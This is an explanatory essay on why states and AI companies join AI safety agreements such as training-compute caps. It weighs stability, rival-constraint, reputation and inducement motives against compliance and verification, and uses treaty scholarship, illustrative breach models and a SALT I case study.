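# Why parties join AI safety agreements, and whether their motives predict compliance

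## The main reasons for signing, and how to test what they predict

An AI safety agreement is a commitment by governments, companies or both to limit, test or disclose what they do with artificial intelligence, because of the harm it could cause. Researchers have worked out one kind, a cap on training runs, in unusual detail. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the cap limits how many operations a signatory may use to train any one model. Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI through its chips and catalogued the inspections, chip registers and satellite searches they include.

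A leading state, a trailing state and a company might all sign the same cap on frontier AI for different reasons. The leader could be the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes its models to be about seven months ahead of China's. US officials might sign because they think a system that nobody can control would hurt them as badly as anyone else, or because a freeze would preserve their lead. The trailing state may have the same fear, but it may also sign because a cap stops the leader first and gives everyone behind it time to catch up. The company may want the cap for safety's sake, or it may want customers and regulators to see its name on the list, or a government may have told it that contracts depend on signing. Because they all sign the same text, it can't be used to tell which of these reasons moved them.

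A party has a *stability motive* when it signs because it thinks mutual restraint lowers a danger to itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control over a superintelligent system as a cost that falls on both the developer and its rival, and shows that a state serves its own interest by stopping if it rates this cost high enough against the prize for winning. A party has a *rival-constraint motive* when it signs because it expects the terms to limit a competitor more than itself. It has a *reputation motive* when it signs to gain or keep the good opinion of voters, customers, regulators, staff or other states. Those audiences may want different things. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, the political scientist Beth Simmons (2010) gives the example of a government that wants to look responsive to interest groups at home and cooperative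 abroad.

*Inducement* is a separate case, in which a threat, payment or favour leads a party to sign regardless of what it thinks of the terms. It overlaps with the other reasons because, as Simmons (1998) points out in *Compliance with International Agreements*, agreements between unequal parties are rarely perfectly voluntary, and a decision to conform can mix obligation with felt coercion. The word is probably most useful where someone can identify the actual threat or payment.

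A state's reason for signing may also differ from its reason for complying later. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and concludes that great powers would keep to a cap mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. A state that signed such a cap out of fear could therefore comply with it to protect its reputation.

### Several motives in one party

The training cap is only a proposal, and the agreements that companies and governments have signed are looser. Some are company pledges, such as the commitments that several companies gave the White House in 2023 and the Frontier Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. Others are voluntary but tied to a law. A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gets a recognised way of showing that it meets the EU's AI Act. Governments also make statements to one another,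 such as the September 2026 understanding described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Some texts combine these types. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) carries the names of nine governments and nine companies, and the AI developers among them promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

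Signatories often have more than one motive. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that he played down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce secretary over chip restrictions. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. He may be right, but it is hard to assign a single motive to an official who wants both mutual restraint in military AI and a permanent lead for American laboratories.

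The record on motives is richer in arms control. In 1969, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon that an arms agreement could preserve equality with the Soviet Union at worst and an American advantage at best (Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*). Defense Department leaders wanted the advantage, State Department leaders wanted equilibrium, and the American position on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came out of their dispute. A company can be divided in the same way, between the people who write its safety policy and the people who set its release dates. The motive that best predicts compliance may be that of whoever will control the decision to comply, who need not be the person who signed.

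Maurer's own scheme identifies three purposes of arms control, each based on a belief about what causes war. People who blame interest groups, above all the military-industrial complex, want *disarmament*, meaning fewer weapons and weaker institutions behind them. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want *stability*, which means limiting those weapons but not defensive ones. Those who blame aggressive states want *advantage*, through agreements that restrain dangerous countries and keep the balance in favour of trustworthy ones.

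Stability in this sense corresponds closely to the stability motive. Advantage corresponds to the rival-constraint motive, except that Maurer's advantage-seekers believe their edge keeps the peace, while a company that wants to slow a competitor need not believe this. Two rivals can even seek advantage through the same treaty if they judge its long-run effects differently and each expects to come out ahead. Disarmament has no counterpart among the motives defined above. It is aimed partly at the signatory's own arms makers, and the closest view in AI, which Finke reports, is that nobody should ever develop certain levels of capability. Maurer lists the purposes of agreements, but people also sign for reasons unrelated to those purposes. His list omits reputation and inducement, although he does mention that a weak leader may accept poor terms for political benefits at home.

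The scheme may be most useful for what it implies about how long parties will stay in an agreement. People who seek stability see the technology itself as the danger, so they tend to regard an agreement as permanent. Those who seek advantage see it as a temporary tool to drop when the competition changes. If that is right, the two motives could produce identical conduct for years and then lead to different decisions about whether to leave.

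### How anyone knows why a party signed

A *stated motive* is the reason a party gives in public when it signs. A *private motive* is the reason shown by internal records made before or at signing. An *inferred motive* is one that an observer attributes to the party based on its situation or behaviour, without a public statement or internal record to support it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Anthropic was also one of the leading developers, so an observer could infer a wish to stay in front behind this stated motive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game that helps a little to distinguish the two. In one pattern of play, the leading firm pauses once it is far enough ahead of what is safe, while the follower keeps racing and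 may draw level. A leader who slows down alone therefore risks its lead, which a firm trying to constrain its rivals would want to protect. Asking everyone to slow down puts that lead at much less risk, and the request fits either motive.

Nobody can directly perceive what someone else is thinking, which O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, calls the fundamental problem of reason attribution. In his example, a leader who signs a ceasefire may want peace, or she may want to rest her troops before attacking again, and the signature looks the same either way.

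O'Mahoney's test for attributing motives is *consilience*. The better attribution is the one that fits several unrelated kinds of evidence, such as statements to different audiences, actions, and the incentives of the situation. A claim that someone lied about a reason then needs a specific ground, such as a contradiction between two of these. O'Mahoney thinks the usual advice to distrust speeches and trust private papers is too simple. Private papers do sometimes expose a pretext. The emperor Charles V publicly justified his war on two Protestant states as punishment for breaking the peace, but told his sister in a letter that it was really about religion. However, an official writing an internal memo may present an idealistic aim as national interest because colleagues respect that more. Public words can also be accurate. A study that O'Mahoney cites compared the political beliefs in John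 F. Kennedy's speeches with those in his recorded private discussions and found a "striking similarity".

Internal records on AI agreements are mostly closed, so analysts rely heavily on inferred motives, which are the weakest kind of evidence about why parties join. O'Mahoney criticises a study of the International Criminal Court that inferred governments' reasons for joining from traits such as democracy scores and civil wars, when several different reasons fitted the same traits. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a state signed an AI agreement to slow the leader just because that state was behind. A state that is behind also has reason to fear that the leader might lose control of its AI.

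A worse mistake is to infer a company's motive for signing from its later breach. Suppose a company signs a pledge to test its models, then skips the tests eighteen months later. A critic concludes that it signed only for the publicity, and counts it as another reputation signer that broke its word. This method cannot disprove the theory that reputation signers break their word, because the critic infers the motive from the breach and then uses the motive to explain it. O'Mahoney makes the general point that an analyst who assumes a reason in order to make sense of an action cannot then use the action as evidence for the reason. Evidence of a motive therefore counts only if it predates the conduct that the motive would explain.

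The rule applies to arms treaties and company pledges alike. Its drawback is that it excludes memoirs, later interviews and most of what former employees say after a quarrel, unless they produce something written at the time. A memo from before the signing still counts if it comes to light decades later. The rule allows inferred motives only when they rest on facts from before the conduct, such as who was ahead when the parties signed. Motives also change, so evidence from a party's third year in an agreement can help explain what it does in the fourth, though not why it joined.

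### What counts as keeping an agreement

*Compliance* is conduct that meets the terms of an agreement, whether or not the agreement caused it. In her 1998 review, Simmons separates it from implementation, which means passing domestic rules intended to bring about compliance, and from effectiveness, since parties can comply fully with a badly designed agreement without reducing the underlying problem. The *treaty effect* is the change in behaviour that an agreement causes, whether the agreement is a treaty or a pledge. The *selection effect*, or screening, occurs when signers behave well because the parties that sign are those already willing to do so.

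In an invented example, 40 of 100 AI developers sign a pledge to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Of those 40, 32 are motivated by stability and eight by reputation.

| Group | Companies | Testing before the pledge | Testing after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed from a stability motive | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Signed for reputation | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Did not sign | 60 | 18 | 18 |

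After the pledge is signed, 90 per cent of signers test their models, compared with 30 per cent of non-signers. Of that 60-point gap, 50 points existed before anyone signed. Only four companies changed what they did, so if the signers would otherwise have carried on as before, the treaty effect is 10 points and selection accounts for the other 50.

Stability signers comply 100 per cent of the time and reputation signers 50 per cent, so motive predicts compliance very well. But the pledge changed the behaviour of half the reputation signers and none of the stability signers. Someone recruiting for the next pledge would therefore choose stability signers to get the highest compliance rate, but reputation signers to change the most behaviour.

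Treaty scholars have argued over real cases like the one in this table. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argued that this is because treaties often ask for little more than states would have done anyway. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because of the legal commitment (constraining) or because of the conditions that led them to sign (screening). Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both, so finding selection does not rule out a treaty effect. The invented pledge both screens and constrains its signatories.

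A simple rate of compliance also combines kinds of conduct that a motive might predict separately. Under the training cap, a signatory could follow the terms as everyone understood them, or follow only their literal wording, for instance by dividing one large project into several runs that each fall below the limit. The two can be hard to tell apart, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap, as Finke notes, and a company that works hard on those may not be cheating. Simmons adds that states are often deliberately ambiguous or slow, and that some sincerely try to comply but fall short.

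A signatory could also breach an agreement secretly by training an oversized model in an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Any record of compliance therefore counts some undetected violators as compliant, and probably more of them where checking is poor. Open withdrawal is easier to observe. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

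The remaining outcome is whether a party accepts or refuses *verification*, the means by which parties check one another's compliance. We treat it separately because parties usually settle it during negotiations, before there is any conduct to check. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that even when states face a grave shared threat, they might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. Finke argues that strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. If so, accepting verification would be a sign of the stability motive. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a company that keeps inspectors out may be planning a breach or may only want to protect its trade secrets.

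## What theory predicts for each motive

A signatory that is tempted to break an agreement stands to gain something from the breach and to lose something if anyone notices. A very simple model can show where its motive for signing might tip the balance. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. In it, a signatory keeps to a limit when

G ≤ p(S + R)

G is the signatory's net gain from a breach, and p is the chance that the other parties detect it. If they do, they stop restraining themselves, and the signatory loses S, the value it placed on their restraint, and suffers R, the damage to its reputation.

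Suppose three developers sign the training cap described earlier, and each could gain a competitive edge worth 10 units by secretly training a larger model. The developer with a stability motive believes the larger model would also put it in 8 units of extra danger, which leaves a net gain of 2. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state's decision to defect in much the same way. The other two ignore the danger, so each has the full 10 to gain. One mainly values the rival's restraint, and the other mainly values its own reputation.

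| Motive for signing | G | S | R | Expected loss at p = 0.5 | Expected loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | 25 | 2 | 13.5 (complies) | 2.7 (complies) |
| Rival-constraint | 10 | 25 | 2 | 13.5 (complies) | 2.7 (breaches) |
| Reputation | 10 | 2 | 25 | 13.5 (complies) | 2.7 (breaches) |

When the chance of detection is 50 per cent, all three signatories comply, so an observer can't tell them apart. At 10 per cent, only the stability signatory complies. A signatory complies when the chance of detection is above p = G/(S + R), which is about 7 per cent for the stability signatory and 37 per cent for the other two.

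The rival-constraint and reputation signatories look identical here, but different events would lead them to breach. Suppose detection stays at 50 per cent and S falls from 25 to 5, perhaps because the rival has run out of money and no longer matters much. The rival-constraint signatory now risks an expected loss of 3.5 for a gain of 10, so it breaches. The reputation signatory never cared much about the rival, so it keeps complying, but it would breach if R fell from 25 to 5, perhaps because customers lost interest in AI safety. The stability signatory would comply even if S fell to 5. But if it decided that larger models were safe, its G would rise to 10, and under weak detection it would breach like the others.

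Theory therefore gives two predictions to test against the record. Motives should matter most where violations are hard to detect, and different events should lead parties with different motives to defect.

Both depend heavily on the stability signatory's low G, which requires it to fear its own AI as well as everyone else's. Some developers may fear only other developers' AI. A company that trusts its own engineers sees no extra danger in its own breach, so it has the same values as the rival-constraint signatory (G = 10, S = 25 and R = 2). It would behave the same way too, even though it signed out of sincere concern. Anyone trying to predict what a party will do when unobserved should probably ask whether that party fears its own AI.

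### What the model leaves out

The model takes the rival's restraint as given, but a real signatory can only estimate it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it believes that others will. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.) They start from what people who favour racing assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in a system that nobody controls, so a state that wants to survive should prefer that nobody races.

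This describes the stability signatory well, and it means that such a signatory can break the terms out of the same fear that led it to sign. One more letter is enough to show how. Let q be its confidence that the rival is complying. If the rival is already training oversized models, the danger exists anyway, so the signatory's own breach adds little and G goes back up to 10. There is also no restraint left to lose, so S is zero. Averaging over the two possibilities, the signatory complies when

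10 − 8q ≤ p(25q + 2)

A party needs to be about 44 per cent confident in its rival when the detection rate is 50 per cent, and 93 per cent confident when the rate is 10 per cent.

That somewhat weakens the earlier result. The stability signatory was the only one that kept to the cap under weak detection, but a party whose rival can't see into its data centres probably can't see into the rival's either. It would have to get its 93 per cent from another source, such as spies or long acquaintance.

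The model also doesn't account for change over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development during which a leading and a trailing country both double their computing power every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster the trailing country could catch up by secretly restarting development. In Gan's example, catching the halted leader would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months by month 24. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter the trailing country, and the two countries will pay for monitoring only up to what they gain from cooperating. The cost of the required monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation is no longer supportable. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation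 from the start.

These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they aren't forecasts. The mechanism matters more than the dates. A deal between two countries could stop holding in the second year even if both signed for the best of reasons and never changed their minds.

Two smaller omissions are easier to repair. An inducement adds another term to the right-hand side, for the payment a party loses or the threatened penalty it suffers after a detected breach. The trigger for an inducement is then the end of the payment or the threat. The second repair is to define p as the chance that others detect a breach and respond to it. Detection doesn't always lead to a response. From the Reagan years onwards, US presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet arms control violations but made no serious move to leave the treaties concerned.

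### Do parties break agreements on purpose?

The formula treats breach as a deliberate decision. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that parties seldom breach deliberately. It attributes most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, parties' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take.

Their example of ambiguity comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which barred its members from imposing import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement" under which Japanese producers limited their own sales. Because the United States itself had imposed no quota, it was unclear whether it had broken the treaty. Their example of incapacity is the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the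 ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully met its requirement to report their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help.

Chayes and Chayes also give a reason to expect motives to matter less after signing. Governments don't have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty they belong to. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade everyone else. A state that joined to hold back a rival might therefore keep complying for years because its ministries have procedures for it. The reputation motive can be an exception. Some states, Chayes and Chayes say, join human rights treaties to appease an audience at home or abroad and have little intention of carrying them out.

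They don't claim to have proved any of this. They think no statistic could show whether states generally keep their word or keep it only when it suits them, so they adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and defend it as useful.

Downs and colleagues reply that states choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may only mean that they chose easy ones. They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make very few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

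They call difficulty *depth*, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5 per cent cut holds if each side can answer a breach by suspending the deal for two periods. Even a threat to end the deal for good can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

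In the model, a deeper agreement raises G. If the training cap were just above what every developer already planned, G might be 1 for all of them. They would all comply even at 10 per cent detection, since the expected loss of 2.7 would still exceed the gain. A shallow agreement therefore can't show whether motives matter, because everyone complies. This may be the most useful point in the dispute for anyone studying AI pledges, since many of them describe what the signatories were already doing.

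The history of oil tankers gives some idea of what happens when motives stay the same and detection improves. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then began to require separate ballast tanks, which cost money and took up cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect, though the owners' motives had presumably not changed. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues reasonably use the case to show that enforcement matters, but the new rule made breaches easier to see and more expensive at the same time, so the case can't separate the two effects.

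Neither side is entirely right. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude, and that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about loosely worded agreements, where a signatory can depart far from the agreement's aims without anyone being able to call it a breach. They are least convincing about agreements that demand a real sacrifice, such as a cap on frontier training.

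The two accounts lead to different expectations about motives. If most breaches come from confusion and incapacity, knowing why a party signed will do little to help an analyst predict compliance, and it would be better to ask how clear the text is and how able the party is to carry it out. If parties breach when they benefit from doing so, motives should start to predict compliance as agreements require larger changes in behavior.

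### Rules that cost a rival more

A rule can be shallow for one signatory and deep for another, and the rival-constraint motive depends on this difference. Economists call it *raising rivals' costs* when a firm profits from a burden that falls harder on its competitors, an idea Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in the 1980s. Suppose a safety standard costs every AI developer $20 million a year in testing. A developer with revenue of $2 billion loses 1 per cent of it. A competitor with revenue of $100 million loses a fifth, and may have to raise its prices or give up. If the large developer then wins over customers who bring in $50 million a year in profit, it gains $30 million a year overall while fully complying with the rule.

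A signatory of this kind should comply visibly, because its own compliance keeps the standard in place. It will also want the standard extended to companies that haven't signed. Its support should weaken when the competitor finds a cheap way to meet the standard or leaves the market, because either event lowers S.

States can do the same with weapons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer stresses that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union was ahead. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) accept this but doubt that it explains much about whether states reach agreements. They argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that a treaty that limits both sides can cost less than an arms race.

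The theory is easy to overuse as an accusation, because a company that sincerely worries about safety will also propose its own practices as the standard for everyone. A signatory's attitude to terms that would hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of its motive.

### Why a willing party may refuse inspection

If detection matters so much, parties that want an agreement should simply agree to inspect one another thoroughly. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why they so often don't. In their model one state may arm in secret, and the other offers it a better deal in return for not arming. When the second state can rely only on its own spies and satellites, the deal deters cheating if

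δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × surplus ≥ δλ × prize − k

In each period, λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side spots an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. The surplus is everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The prize is how much better off the cheater would be with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.55, so the cheater has a 55 per cent chance of losing its share of the surplus in that period.

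This is a more careful version of G ≤ p(S + R), except that Coe and Vaynman assume successful cheating always becomes known, because a state with new weapons wants others to know about them. That assumption may not hold for AI, since a developer with an oversized model might prefer to use it secretly.

Motives hardly appear in their theory, and they think that is right. With enough monitoring, they write, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests", meaning a wish to overturn the existing balance. They also show that if inspection revealed only cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that motives predict compliance, and the model above partly supports it, since all three signatories comply once detection is good enough.

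Inspection reveals more than whether a state is cheating. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspection has to be intrusive enough to expose cheating, but not so intrusive that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If the least inspection that would deter cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would honour one.

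Their starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. That office had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

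Negotiators can soften the trade-off, as they did in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial secrets. The two sides then settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

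The same problem arises in data centres. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors checking the amount of computing power could also learn about the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. AI also has many civilian uses, and Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be harder when a banned activity looks like an ordinary one. How much inspection a party accepts may therefore depend more on the secrets it keeps at the site than on why it signed. A frightened state with many secrets could refuse inspectors whom a cynical state with few secrets would let in.

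When inspection is too dangerous, states can still limit whatever they can observe from outside. Between the world wars, the naval powers capped large warships, which took years to build in open yards, but did not limit armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought inspection was unnecessary for checking the number of ships, but their weight was harder to judge. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size, that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit of 33,000, and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Breaches were concentrated in the part of the treaty that was hardest to check, as the model would suggest. But navies on several sides cheated on weight, and nobody has sorted them by motive, so this is evidence about detection only.

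How much inspection a party demands depends on what it believes about the other parties. In Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a state's opponent has either a high or a low incentive to violate a deal. A state that is sure its opponent will cheat signs nothing, and one that is sure of its opponent's restraint can manage with an informal understanding. Formal agreements become more likely between these extremes, when upheaval in the opponent's domestic politics has shaken the state's earlier belief. A state that used to trust its opponent then hedges with light reporting, while one that used to distrust its opponent risks cooperating but insists on intensive monitoring. If Vaynman is right, a party's reputation for bad motives affects how much inspection others demand of it.

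### Signals that cost something

All this would be easier if parties could prove their intentions, and the theory of *costly signalling* describes when they can. An action reveals something about a party only if a different sort of party would have found it too burdensome. The economist Michael Spence used education as his example. Employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one.

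Suppose a safety pledge earns a company goodwill worth 5 units and costs almost nothing to sign. Every company signs, whatever it plans to do, so readers can't infer motives from the list of signatories. Now suppose the pledge adds outside audits that cost each signatory 3 units. A company that intends to comply still gains 2 by signing. A company that intends to cheat also expects to lose 8 from being caught, so it would lose 11 to gain 5 and doesn't sign.

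James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguishes two ways for a state to make a signal costly. It can *sink costs*, which means bearing them at once whatever happens later, as a government does when it builds and staffs an inspection centre. Or it can *tie its hands*, which means arranging to be penalised only if it breaks its word, as a leader does by making a promise so public that voters would punish a retreat. Tying hands changes later conduct as well as revealing intentions, because it raises R. If the rival-constraint signatory in the first table raised its R from 2 to 25 by making loud public promises, its tipping point would fall from 37 per cent detection to 20 per cent, but it would still cheat at 10 per cent. Public promises seem to work best for behaviour that the public has some chance of seeing.

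Accepting inspection can signal that a party intends to comply, because inspection harms a cheater more than an honest party. But the signal is reliable only if inspection does little harm to honest parties, and it can harm those with secrets to protect, as in Iraq's case. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a party's intentions than an acceptance.

### Predictions by motive

Exit clauses may reveal motives too. The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed either side to withdraw at short notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its "supreme interests", and each side decided for itself whether this had happened. A stability signatory needs an exit like this in case others cheat, but it should want a long notice period so that no one can surprise it by withdrawing suddenly. A rival-constraint signatory, which sees the agreement as temporary, should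 want an easy exit or an expiry date. A reputation signatory has less use for a formal exit because leaving attracts the attention it wants to avoid, so it should prefer vague terms that it can quietly reinterpret. A signatory that was paid or pressed to join should want its obligations to end when the payment or pressure does.

The table shows what theory predicts for each motive when an agreement demands real sacrifices from its parties. The predictions assume that a party that signs for the sake of stability fears its own breach as well as breaches by others, and trusts its rival enough to keep complying itself.

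| Motive | Conduct that others can see | Conduct that is hard to see | Preferred exit clause | Verification demanded of others | Verification accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Complies | Complies, unless it comes to suspect cheating or stops believing in the danger | Long notice, with release if others cheat | Strong, and stronger the less it trusts them | Strong, up to the point where inspection exposes its secrets |
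| Rival-constraint | Complies while the terms still hold the rival back | Breaches if the gain is large | Short notice or an expiry date | Strong, aimed at the rival's main advantages | As little as the rival will settle for |
| Reputation | Complies while its audience cares | Breaches, or keeps only to the letter | Vague terms in place of a formal exit | Little | Public reports and announced audits, but not surprise inspections |
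| Inducement | Complies while the payment or threat lasts | Does the minimum | Release when the payment or threat ends | Little | Whatever the paying or threatening party insists on |

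## The SALT agreements: private aims and later conduct

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, are a good test of these predictions because much of the American record is now open. Historians can compare what officials wanted before they signed with what the two governments did over the next thirty years. The Soviet record is much thinner. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements.

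The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It banned any defence of the whole country and let each side defend only two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. To prevent a nationwide defence, the treaty also restricted large radars, allowed only 15 ABM launchers at test ranges, and forbade either side to test anti-aircraft equipment against strategic missiles. It had no expiry date. Supporters of such a treaty usually argued that a country able to shoot down most of a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through.

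The Interim Agreement covered offensive weapons and ran for five years. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, and set separate ceilings for missiles on submarines. It limited launchers because satellites could see them. Sidney Graybeal, who took part in the talks, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the United States had shifted its focus from missiles to launchers around 1966 for this reason.

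Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its *national technical means*, meaning its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things in ways that impeded verification.

### What American officials wanted

Kissinger's memo to Nixon of 23 May 1969 included a paper by his staff that listed three objectives behind the interest in an agreement (Kissinger 1969, *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*). One was to secure equality at worst and an American edge at best. The others were to save money and to make both sides less nervous about threats to their forces. The paper therefore included both stability and constraining a rival among the motives.

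The staff doubted that the options under study would achieve any of this. They estimated that a ban on both ABMs and multiple warheads would leave American retaliatory power unchanged but raise Soviet retaliatory power by over 70 per cent, enough to kill more than half of all Americans. Their preferred option kept American ABMs, multiple warheads and bombers, but they found it hard to see why the Soviets would accept it. Kissinger's tentative view was that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", though three years later he helped to conclude a treaty that came close to banning them.

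Congress did much to bring about the change, as Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. In 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better ABM system than the Soviets could build. They wanted an agreement that allowed all twelve sites of the planned Safeguard system. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, thought any deployment would upset the balance and wanted a freeze. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president's casting vote saved it.

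Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for twelve sites soon. They began to favour a tight limit because it would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress would fund. Smith and Rogers already wanted a tight limit for their own reasons. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

The two factions still disagreed about the technology, and this became obvious when the politics shifted. In the summer of 1970, senators seemed willing to pay for more ABM sites if the sites defended missile fields in the Midwest. By 1971 the Pentagon was insisting on four American bases to one Soviet base. The delegations argued about this for most of a year, while the Americans reduced their demand to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed to place thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets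 kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. The American proposals are unusually clear evidence of a rival-constraint motive, which can't be seen in the equal limits of the final text.

The advantage faction did get concessions in less conspicuous parts of the treaty. A complete ban on ABMs would have been easier to verify, since any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of undetected Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The treaty also left research on exotic technologies unrestricted, short of testing. The Pentagon and Kissinger's staff insisted on a clause that allowed either side to withdraw, which the American stability faction and the Soviet delegation both considered unnecessary.

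In theory, a party that signs to constrain its rival should want an easy exit, and in this case it did. It should also demand strong verification of its rival, but Laird and Packard traded verification away. The second prediction failed because the same rules bind both sides. A test ban strict enough to expose any Soviet ABM work would also have stopped the American work they cared about more.

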